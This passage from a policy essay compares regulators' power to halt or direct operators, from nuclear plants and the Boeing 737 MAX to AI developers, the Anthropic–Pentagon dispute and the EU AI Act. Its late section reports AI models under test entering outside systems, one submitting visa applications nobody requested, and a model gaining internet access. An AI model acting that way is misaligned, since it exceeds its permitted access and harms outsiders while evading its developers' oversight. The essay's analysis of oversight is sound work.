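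GAO recommended that the NRC look for early signs of decline in operators' safety management. The NRC refused, arguing that regulators are "not charged with managing" plants and that direct involvement in a company's safety culture would amount to management. GAO replied that it wanted the agency to analyse information, not prescribe how plants were run. The Toronto police board made a similar mistake before the G20 summit, when its members thought that a ban on giving orders also stopped them from asking questions.

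### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before airlines may fly it. It delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the company pays them. In 2019 Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all this work itself.

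Boeing's 737 MAX had a new automatic system, called MCAS, that relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor showed it was too high. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, letting it move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The US House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that the FAA officials who let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know about this change. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS acted wrongly, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the result, but the agency itself did not.

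Boeing kept its responsibility for the design, as the IAEA's principle would require of a nuclear operator, but the FAA had too little knowledge of its own to judge the design. A regulator can therefore weaken its separation from an operator as much by delegating to it as by directing it.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling such a fault, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. That December, the FAA estimated internally that, without a fix, the fault might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It accepted the risk for the months a fix would take, much as the NRC had accepted seven more weeks of operation at Davis-Besse. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after the same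 kind of fault, killing 157 people.

China's regulator grounded the MAX the next day, pointing to the similarities between the two crashes. Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March, but that evening Elwell said the FAA's review provided "no basis" for grounding it. Canada grounded it on 13 March and the United States did so a few hours later, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site linked the two flights.

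The FAA had waited for evidence of a common cause before grounding the aircraft, while China treated two similar crashes of a new model within five months as reason enough. No one died because of the three-day wait, but it hurt the FAA's standing with other regulators, who had usually followed its lead. The months between the crashes mattered far more, because grounding the aircraft then would have prevented the second crash. But the FAA would have had to act on one accident and a statistical estimate.

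The American grounding lasted until November 2020, when the FAA lifted it and issued an airworthiness directive, a binding order requiring airlines to install Boeing's new software and make several other changes. Aviation regulators issue many such directions. They are easier to justify than telling a doctor how to treat a patient, because aircraft of the same model are largely alike and the manufacturer has usually designed the repair. An airline can also ask to use a different method if it can show that it would be equally safe.

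### Is a production cap a halt or a direction?

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. On 24 January the FAA announced that it would not let Boeing expand MAX production, which in effect capped output at 38 a month. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025 after reviewing Boeing's production lines, and Boeing planned to seek 47 during 2026.

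On the choice test, the FAA's cap on Boeing's production was a partial halt, like banning a surgeon from spinal operations, even though the number of aircraft to build is normally a business decision. Boeing could still build up to 38 aircraft a month with whatever staff, suppliers and checks it chose. An order to have a second mechanic inspect every bolt would have been a direction. The cap was also a halt on the responsibility test, because an airline short of aircraft could blame the FAA, but Boeing would still be to blame for a missing bolt.

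The conditions for lifting the cap could have made it a direction, as they can with other halts. The FAA monitored several measures of quality, such as how much work Boeing had to redo, but Boeing could still choose among many ways to improve them.

For more than a year, the cap did not reduce output. Boeing built fewer than 38 aircraft a month through 2024, partly because of a strike, and reached the limit only in 2025. But Boeing did have to satisfy the FAA before it could expand production beyond the cap. A regulator can also use a cap when a complete stop would be disproportionate. Patten's commission wanted the police board in Northern Ireland to have this kind of lesser power.

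### What made halting workable

Physical standards made it possible to settle some of these disputes. Chevron and the inspector disagreed about the stairs until someone tested the metal against a published standard. But such standards can still miss a danger. The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute of unexplained leakage from a reactor's cooling system, a limit based on what operators could measure in 1973. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit.

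The NRC also has resident inspectors, who work at the plants full time. One of its inspectors saw a sleeping operator at Peach Bottom two years before the shutdown, but the NRC learned how common the sleeping had become only after a tip. The inspectors at Davis-Besse saw signs of corrosion but didn't recognise them. Inspectors on site need to know what past failures looked like, and they need specialists they can tell when something looks odd.

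Regulators could tell from records of past failures where to look. After the cracking at Oconee, the industry and the NRC ranked 69 reactors by how closely their age and operating temperature matched those of the cracked reactors, which put Davis-Besse among the dozen of greatest concern. The NRC made less use of the records on corrosion, though they were just as useful. Two plants had found serious corrosion on their reactor lids in 1987, and French regulators required extensive inspections for cracked nozzles. But in 1999 the NRC closed the office that studied operating experience across the industry.

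It also helped that other suppliers could replace the lost electricity. Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. The company spent more than half of that on buying electricity elsewhere.

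## Do the reasons for operational independence apply to AI developers?

Police chiefs, central bankers, doctors and reactor operators all have some freedom from outside orders, but for different reasons. Each reason starts from a premise about the operator or its overseer:

1. Impartial treatment: the operator has power over particular people, and a politician who could direct it would help friends and hurt opponents.
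2. Credible commitment: the overseer will be tempted to break a promise that people need to rely on, and they will believe the promise only if somebody else makes the decision.
3. Knowledge: the operator understands the work better than the overseer and can react faster.
4. Undivided responsibility: an operator looks hardest for faults when it must answer for them, and outside orders give it an excuse.
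5. Political misuse: anyone who can direct the operator can use its capabilities to hold on to power.

If the premise is true of an operator, outsiders have a reason not to direct it. An AI developer differs from a police force or a central bank because it is a company that can earn more by releasing a model before its rivals do. And if its model helps someone spread a virus, most of the victims will be neither its customers nor its shareholders.

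### Impartiality and commitment

Lord Denning wanted to stop ministers from ordering the police to prosecute a particular person. A developer cannot prosecute anyone, and an overseer that halts a model halts it for the government's supporters and opponents alike. The need for impartiality therefore gives developers little claim to operational independence.

Developers do make decisions about individuals. They close accounts, refuse requests and influence how a model answers questions about a politician. If a minister made a company cut off a named journalist, that would be an abuse much like a politically motivated arrest. This is a reason to protect users, which a ban on orders about particular people or opinions would do. Such a ban would still let an overseer halt a model that helps people make viruses, provided the overseer treated a rival's equally dangerous model the same way.

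The commitment argument is mostly a reason to give the final decision to someone other than the developer. In monetary policy, the central bank gets the decision because the minister is tempted to break a promise. In AI, the developer is tempted too. It may sincerely promise to stop work if a model becomes too dangerous, but a rival may be weeks from release when that happens. Since the developer judges for itself whether the condition has been met, it can decide that the model is not quite dangerous enough.

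A minister may also be the wrong person to hold the power to halt AI developers. Governments want economic growth before elections and want national companies to stay ahead of foreign ones, so a minister who promised to halt dangerous models might not do it. This commitment problem is a reason to insulate whoever holds the power from political pressure, as the law insulates central bankers.

Developers can reply that they need a commitment from the state because a company spends heavily on a model before earning anything from it. If the state could then seize or redesign the model, investors would anticipate this and invest less, which economists call the hold-up problem. This is a good argument for predictable rules, but not for exempting developers from state intervention. Drug companies still invest in trials that the FDA can halt, and published regulations set out the grounds for halting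 them.

### Knowledge, responsibility and political misuse

A developer's engineers know what went into a model and which fixes they have already tried. An official who told them how to train the next one would usually know less, and the method might be out of date by the time the order arrived. Halting a model takes less knowledge than directing its training, because the overseer has to recognise a danger but not work out how to fix it.

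The strongest objection to deferring to developers' expertise is that they don't understand their models well either. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that new capabilities can surprise even a model's developers, and that nobody understands well how the computing power used in training relates to performance. US Justice Department lawyers told a court in July 2026 that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

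This objection weakens a developer's claim that others should trust its forecasts, but it does not give officials a better method. An official who prescribes a training technique is also guessing, and if the guess is wrong, every developer required to use the technique will make the same mistake. A mistaken halt also does harm, but the overseer can lift it. Ignorance makes halts harder to end, though, because the developer may not know of a fix that would satisfy the overseer.

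An overseer sometimes knows more than the developer. An institute that tests several companies' models can notice patterns that no single company would see, and intelligence agencies may know who is trying to steal the weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to protect weights from determined states without government help. The knowledge argument could therefore favour letting the overseer order a particular security measure, even though such an order would be a direction.

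The argument from responsibility also applies mainly to the power to direct, because a developer directed to use a safety technique can blame the overseer if it fails. The objection is that a developer may be responsible for a disaster it cannot pay for. Suppose that delaying a flawed model would cost a developer $1 billion, and that releasing it now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $2 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the delay is worthwhile. But if the company is worth $300 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $300 million. A company that considered only its own finances would release the model, even if it knew the odds exactly.

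Nuclear operators have a similar problem, since a meltdown can cost more than the plant's owner is worth. Their regulators leave them with prime responsibility for safety but can still shut down their plants. The gap between private and public losses is also a reason to let an overseer halt an AI developer's model. It is a weaker reason to let the overseer direct the developer, because an overseer that only halts the model leaves the developer responsible for repairing it.

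Political misuse may be a greater danger with AI than with the police. A government that wants to spy on its critics needs many people to do the work, and some may refuse or talk to a newspaper. If officials could direct how developers train their models, they might get the same work from software that does not object. They could not do this with only the power to halt developers.

An official could use the threat of a halt to direct a company, for example by saying that its main product will stay on sale only if it does the government a favour. Similarly, a minister who can dismiss a chief constable may not need to give him orders. A power to halt therefore needs a legal trigger and outside review to keep it from becoming a power to direct.

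Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has accepted a similar distinction. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Amodei argued in June that officials should be able to "block or deter deployment" when outside assessors judge a frontier model's risks unacceptable. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Days later, an export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

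### The case for putting the state in charge

A company can also misuse AI, and voters cannot remove its managers. Some people therefore want the state to direct or own advanced AI development. Their best argument may be that a company would bear less of the loss from a disaster than the public would. If a disaster cost $2 trillion, the loss would fall largely on the government's own citizens, so the government has more reason than the company to take all of it into account. A single national project would also have no domestic rival to race against.

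*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* gives reasons why the United States might start such a project, but takes no position on whether doing so would be wise. The state was heavily involved in developing nuclear weapons and space technology, whereas private companies are building advanced AI with little oversight. The government could also protect model weights better than companies can. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI.

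The US government might not have to buy the companies. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept contracts needed for national defence. The government might use this power to take most of the available computing capacity, which would in effect stop others from training frontier models. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this.

The paper proposes seven safeguards for such a project. Engineers would report to its leaders on a fixed schedule, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. Urgent warnings would use a channel modelled on CRITIC, an American intelligence system that in its first year cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Technical staff as well as leaders could start an emergency pause, and staff who disagreed with a decision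 could have a representative argue their case anonymously. Congress would create an expert board that could approve or refuse the training of new models. Other safeguards include internal auditors, a body to track rival countries' progress, tools for verifying an international agreement, and limits on using AI to speed up the research.

The board would have approval power over the project. Overseeing the project might be harder than overseeing companies, because a government can classify the evidence. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably also dismiss the board's members at will.

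Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, researchers at the think tank Forethought, argued in 2024 that a single project would dangerously concentrate power, because competing developers check one another and the government. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in 2025 that a rival state might sabotage an American Manhattan Project for AI rather than wait for it to succeed. The commission's proposal also weakens the claim that a state would be more careful than a company, because the commission wanted the government to take part in order to win a race.

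A power to halt lets a government act on harms that a company ignores, without giving the government control of the company's models. But this power cannot make a company careful, and the case for public control would become stronger if several companies kept failing the same tests.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic change the terms on which it supplied AI. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

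That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

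On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the military, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted later that month that no domestic company had received that label before.

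### A customer's terms and a regulator's orders

A customer may insist on almost any lawful term, and a supplier who dislikes it can give up the sale. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) acknowledges that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. But a company cannot avoid a regulator's direction by giving up one customer.

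Under the choice test, "all lawful uses" was not a direction as long as Anthropic could refuse and lose only the department's business. Using the Defense Production Act would have made it one, because Anthropic would have had to supply Claude on the department's terms.

The ban on dealing with military contractors is harder to classify. It did not order Anthropic to do anything, but it penalized refusal in a way an ordinary customer could not, by costing the company business that had nothing to do with the military. Anthropic gave the courts evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

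Even ordinary contract terms can restrict developers if the buyer is large enough. By the summer the government had proposed terms that would let it use any AI tool it buys however it chooses, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. A developer could refuse these terms, but it would lose the whole federal market.

The government made its own argument for operational independence. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, said that a company may decline the government's business but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Unlike Amodei, a president answers to voters for a war. Thayer's side can also fairly say that Congress should change surveillance law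 if it is out of date.

Officials also gave practical reasons. Emil Michael, an under secretary, said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time to ask for an exception. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Michael wrote that the episode made officials doubt whether the company would keep its software working.

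Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. The company also gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, change or shut down Claude once the model is on military systems. It described its restrictions as product advice based on how its models behave, and said it was not second-guessing the military's expertise.

The argument from developers' technical expertise is persuasive for autonomous weapons. A helicopter manufacturer can say that its aircraft is unsafe above a certain height without claiming authority over the air force. The argument is less persuasive for surveillance, which Claude might do quite well. Anthropic warned that the model could collect more information than its user intended, but the company's main objection was to what the law allows. It was entitled to refuse on grounds of conscience, but its engineers know no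 more than anyone else about how much surveillance a democracy should permit.

One company's refusal is also weak protection against misuse. WNYC reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond first. The law in that case concerned sabotage by an adversary, and the government's behaviour did not suggest that it feared sabotage. It had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract that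 "we are very close here". Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

A different court, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. This designation rested on a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority read the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions for ever. They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

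Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive and subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security.

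Henderson's warning matters for government direction of AI developers more generally. If the government may attach a security label to any supplier that openly refuses a term, it can pressure developers without passing a law about how they should work. The majority had a point too, since an army cannot easily rely on a supplier that might train the next version to refuse some of its tasks. But the department could have dealt with that risk by testing each new version, as it already did, or by buying from someone else.

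Both rulings stand for now because they concern different laws. The department may keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's decision against the broader measures was still in effect after the September ruling. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

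## What AI institutes can do now, and what goes wrong when no one can order a halt

The Department of War could pressure Anthropic because it was a large customer and could invoke security laws. The institutes that test frontier models for danger have much less leverage. In Britain and the United States, they test by agreement, and a developer that dislikes their findings can release the model anyway. By contrast, a European Union law lets an overseer take a frontier model off the market.

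### Britain and the United States: testing by consent

AISI can only scrutinise and recommend, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it would need legislation to test a model without the developer's consent. Britain regulates AI mostly when someone uses it, as a minister told the Commons in May 2026, according to Westminster Brief. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans, for instance, answers to the financial regulators, but no regulator is responsible for checking the model itself before its release. The minister added that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government bring unregulated chatbots under its rules.

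The current American arrangement dates from 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. He had planned to sign a similar one on 21 May but drew back, worried that it would harm American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray describes the process that the order sets up:

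1. A group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, develops secret tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can use the model early to strengthen their defences.

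Developers can decline to take part. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and Crowell & Moring say it gives the government no ability to stop a public launch. If the NSA's testers found that a model could break into hospital networks, the developer could still release it the next day. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people make biological viruses would not qualify for review.

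In October the government took a firmer tone when a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that AI companies must report and remedy security incidents involving their models. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the statement included no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, so the requirement resembles the FDA's request to Sarepta more than a clinical hold. Companies that want the government's goodwill will probably comply anyway.

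The American government can also use laws written for other purposes against a developer, as it did with export controls in June.

### The European Union: a power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, authority over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Four articles let the Commission enforce these duties:

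- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can require access to the model, including its source code.
- Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

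The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. In late 2025 it proposed postponing other parts of the Act, which cover high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, but the proposal did not change the enforcement date for these duties.

Article 93 uses the word "request", but these requests are orders, because a developer can be fined for refusing. Under the choice test, an order to withdraw a model is a halt, because the developer can then choose to repair the model or replace it. An order to reduce a risk might be a direction, depending on how precisely the Commission specified the method. Strangely, the Act sets a stricter condition for this milder measure. The Commission may order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it may order a withdrawal wherever that is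 "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect strong evidence in both cases, since EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

Before using Article 93, the Commission may hold talks with the developer, which can offer commitments to reduce the risk. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and take no further action. FirstEnergy similarly avoided a shutdown at Davis-Besse by offering measures that an official later called window dressing. Binding commitments improve on that only if the Commission's experts can tell which ones would work.

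The fine may also be too small to make a company obey. For example, a developer with sales of €20 billion a year, including €4 billion from one model in the EU, would risk a fine of up to €600 million if it refused to withdraw that model. That is less than two months of the sales it would lose by withdrawing it. The company might still obey, because the Commission could probably fine it again and few companies want an open fight with the EU.

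The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission can't use Article 93 to stop the first training run of an unreleased model. The Act may not apply at all to a model that only the developer's own staff use.

### Two American states: disclosure and penalties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some of this earlier work. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to summarize for the state the risks from using models internally. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

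New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed, in 2025, would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, negotiated with the governor, does not include that ban.

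Neither state's law lets officials halt a model. Even the disclosure rules may not last, because, as Ropes & Gray notes, President Trump told federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

Any of these authorities can make recommendations, so they differ mainly in the other four powers.

| Authority | Scrutiny | Approval power | Halt order | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (AISI) | With the developer's consent | None | None | None |
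| United States (June order and October statement) | Testing with consent; incident reports mandatory, but with no stated penalty | Expressly disclaimed | None | None, apart from the demand to put incidents right |
| EU (European Commission) | Compulsory | None | Yes, for models on the market | Possible, through orders to reduce a risk |
| California | Compulsory disclosure | None | None | None |
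| New York, from 2027 | Compulsory disclosure | None | None | None |

### How AISI lost its early access

Testing by consent served AISI well at first. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had received Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September Anthropic did not give AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1. The company said the model was available only to certain American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

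On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. An American official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing new models with partners, and also cited the fact that "they're American companies."

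On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House would again let developers give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The dispute had been public for 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its access for granted.

The American government had a sensible reason for going first, since a model that finds software flaws is safer to share once the software's owners have repaired them. But AISI's findings can influence a release only if it tests the model beforehand. To do that, AISI turned out to need consent from both the developer and the developer's government, and either could withdraw it without breaking any law.

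Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test models, but this would not fully solve the problem. Under such a law, Anthropic would have faced a British demand and an American request, and could not have satisfied both. Britain's obvious sanction would be to ban the sale of an untested model in the country. That would have achieved nothing with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it to British customers.

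### The Commons report and the letter to the Prime Minister

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on AI safety on 18 November. It found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. no definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds;
2. no statutory power to obtain access to models;
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims;
4. weak controls on training, containment and internal deployment;
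5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release;
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents;
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment;
8. too few safeguards for irreversible release;
9. inadequate liability and redress;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee made recommendations on every gap and thought the government might need to combine five approaches: laws aimed at known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

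Several of these gaps could keep a power to halt from working. An overseer without access or incident reports would often not know when to use it, as with the Texas Medical Board in the case of Christopher Duntsch. And without an agreed threshold, every halt would begin with an argument about how much risk is acceptable.

Eleven days after the report came out, AISI's directors sent the warning that Burnham made public. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is listed as published on 30 November, the day he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. Burnham read parts of the letter to them, and Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The passages quoted there are more cautious than the headlines. The directors saw evidence that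 using AI to build new models speeds up development, but wrote that how far this will go is "highly uncertain". They used the same words about their fear that AI could outpace human control. They were more direct about current safety methods, which they said have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times.

Burnham's reply was mainly diplomatic. He proposed four principles for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and the use of AI for good. He suggested that outside experts might work inside the labs. At home, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Prime Minister's Office cited £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services. It also said that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

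None of this gives anyone in Britain the power to halt a model. The principle of human control comes closest, because it requires that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Burnham did not explain who "we" are. If he meant the developers' engineers, the principle is about building models that people can switch off, but if he meant governments, Britain would need a new law.

Narayan (2026) told Byrne in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That month the government declined to support a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligent AI but was exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Others want a regulator with its own powers, including Parliament's human rights committee (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*) and the Ada Lovelace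 Institute, a research group (MLex, 2026, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*).

### The argument for a power to halt

The case for letting a public authority halt a developer's work has four premises:

1. A frontier model may cause severe harm.
2. Much of that harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision to build or release it.
3. The developer's own incentive to stop in time is too weak.
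4. No other remedy would stop it in time.

If all four are true, a dangerous model will sometimes keep running because nobody with a reason to stop it is able to. To conclude that an authority should have the power to stop such models, we must also assume that it would not do more damage with that power than it prevented.

The evidence for severe harm is still mostly forecasts and early signs. The committee cites the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, as saying that rogue actors are interested in using AI for attacks and biological weapons. Burnham told MPs that organisations reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Part of that rise could come from victims getting better at recognising AI's role. But the premise holds if there is a realistic chance of disaster. The NRC also had no proof of a leak at Davis-Besse,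 where a reactor kept running with a hole in its lid.

The second premise is hard to dispute. An airline passenger chooses to fly, but someone who catches an engineered virus may never have heard of the AI model that helped make it.

The public would lose more in a disaster than the developer would, which supports the third premise. Statements from some developers support it too. Burnham said that people in the labs had told him intervention was needed, and Amodei called on governments in September to "pace the frontier", as Cavanaugh and Camilleri report. A company that wants to slow down but fears its rivals has a good reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Developers also have a self-interested reason to make such statements, because leading companies can gain from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. The statements also suggest that some managers care about more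 than their company's finances, which counts a little against the premise.

The fourth premise is about speed. A flaw might carry a 1% chance of causing a disaster in each week that a model stays in use. If a lawsuit takes six months to get the model withdrawn, the chance that the disaster happens first is about 23%. If an inspector can stop the model in two days, the chance is about 0.3%.

Some legal remedies are faster than an ordinary lawsuit. A court can grant an urgent injunction within days, but somebody must first know about the danger and have legal grounds to sue. British ministers might also try the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them ban specified activities by emergency regulations. These lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. The Act applies only when an emergency is happening or about to happen, so it fits a spreading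 cyberattack better than a worrying test result. Ministers did not use it even for the Covid pandemic. The fourth premise is therefore fairly strong for dangers that testers find early, but weaker once a crisis is obvious.

### The incidents of 2026

Several AI models got into outside computer systems in 2026 while their developers were testing them. The Hugging Face break-in was one case, and Anthropic, Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other organisations' systems. In four of Anthropic's cases, the company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet.

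In another case, Anthropic told the US State Department on 8 October that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. No one processed them, according to Aydogan. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that this incident prompted the White House task force to demand incident reports, its first action.

These incidents clearly support the premise about outsiders, since Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of OpenAI's test. They are weaker evidence of severe harm, because the known damage was limited. But they show that a model can do something illegal that nobody asked for, and that its developer may not notice for months.

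But a power to take products off the market would not have prevented any of these incidents, because the models acted during tests and overseers learned of it afterwards. Rules on containment might have prevented some of the intrusions, and prompt reports might have helped prevent the later ones. A halt order would have been useful only after the first incident, to stop similar tests until the developer had shown that its test environment was sealed. The order would have to be narrow, because stopping all testing would also stop the work that reveals what a model can do.

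So the incidents support mandatory reporting and some authority over internal work more strongly than they support a power limited to products on sale. In a letter published by the House of Commons, the British MP Chi Onwurah asked the government whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI twice stopped some of its work without an order from a regulator. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

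Opponents of a power to halt can point out that OpenAI acted without waiting for an official to understand the problem. A regulator might not even have contacted the company before the pause ended. OpenAI also reported in November that its frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Supporters can reply that OpenAI alone decided what to stop, for how long, and whether the repairs were good enough, while its rivals did not have to stop. The pause also did not keep OpenAI from selling new models. It launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna two days after the second pause began. The promises to halt that METR compares would be hardest to keep when a developer had to hold back a finished model while a competitor sold one, which is a much bigger sacrifice than an eleven-day break in training.

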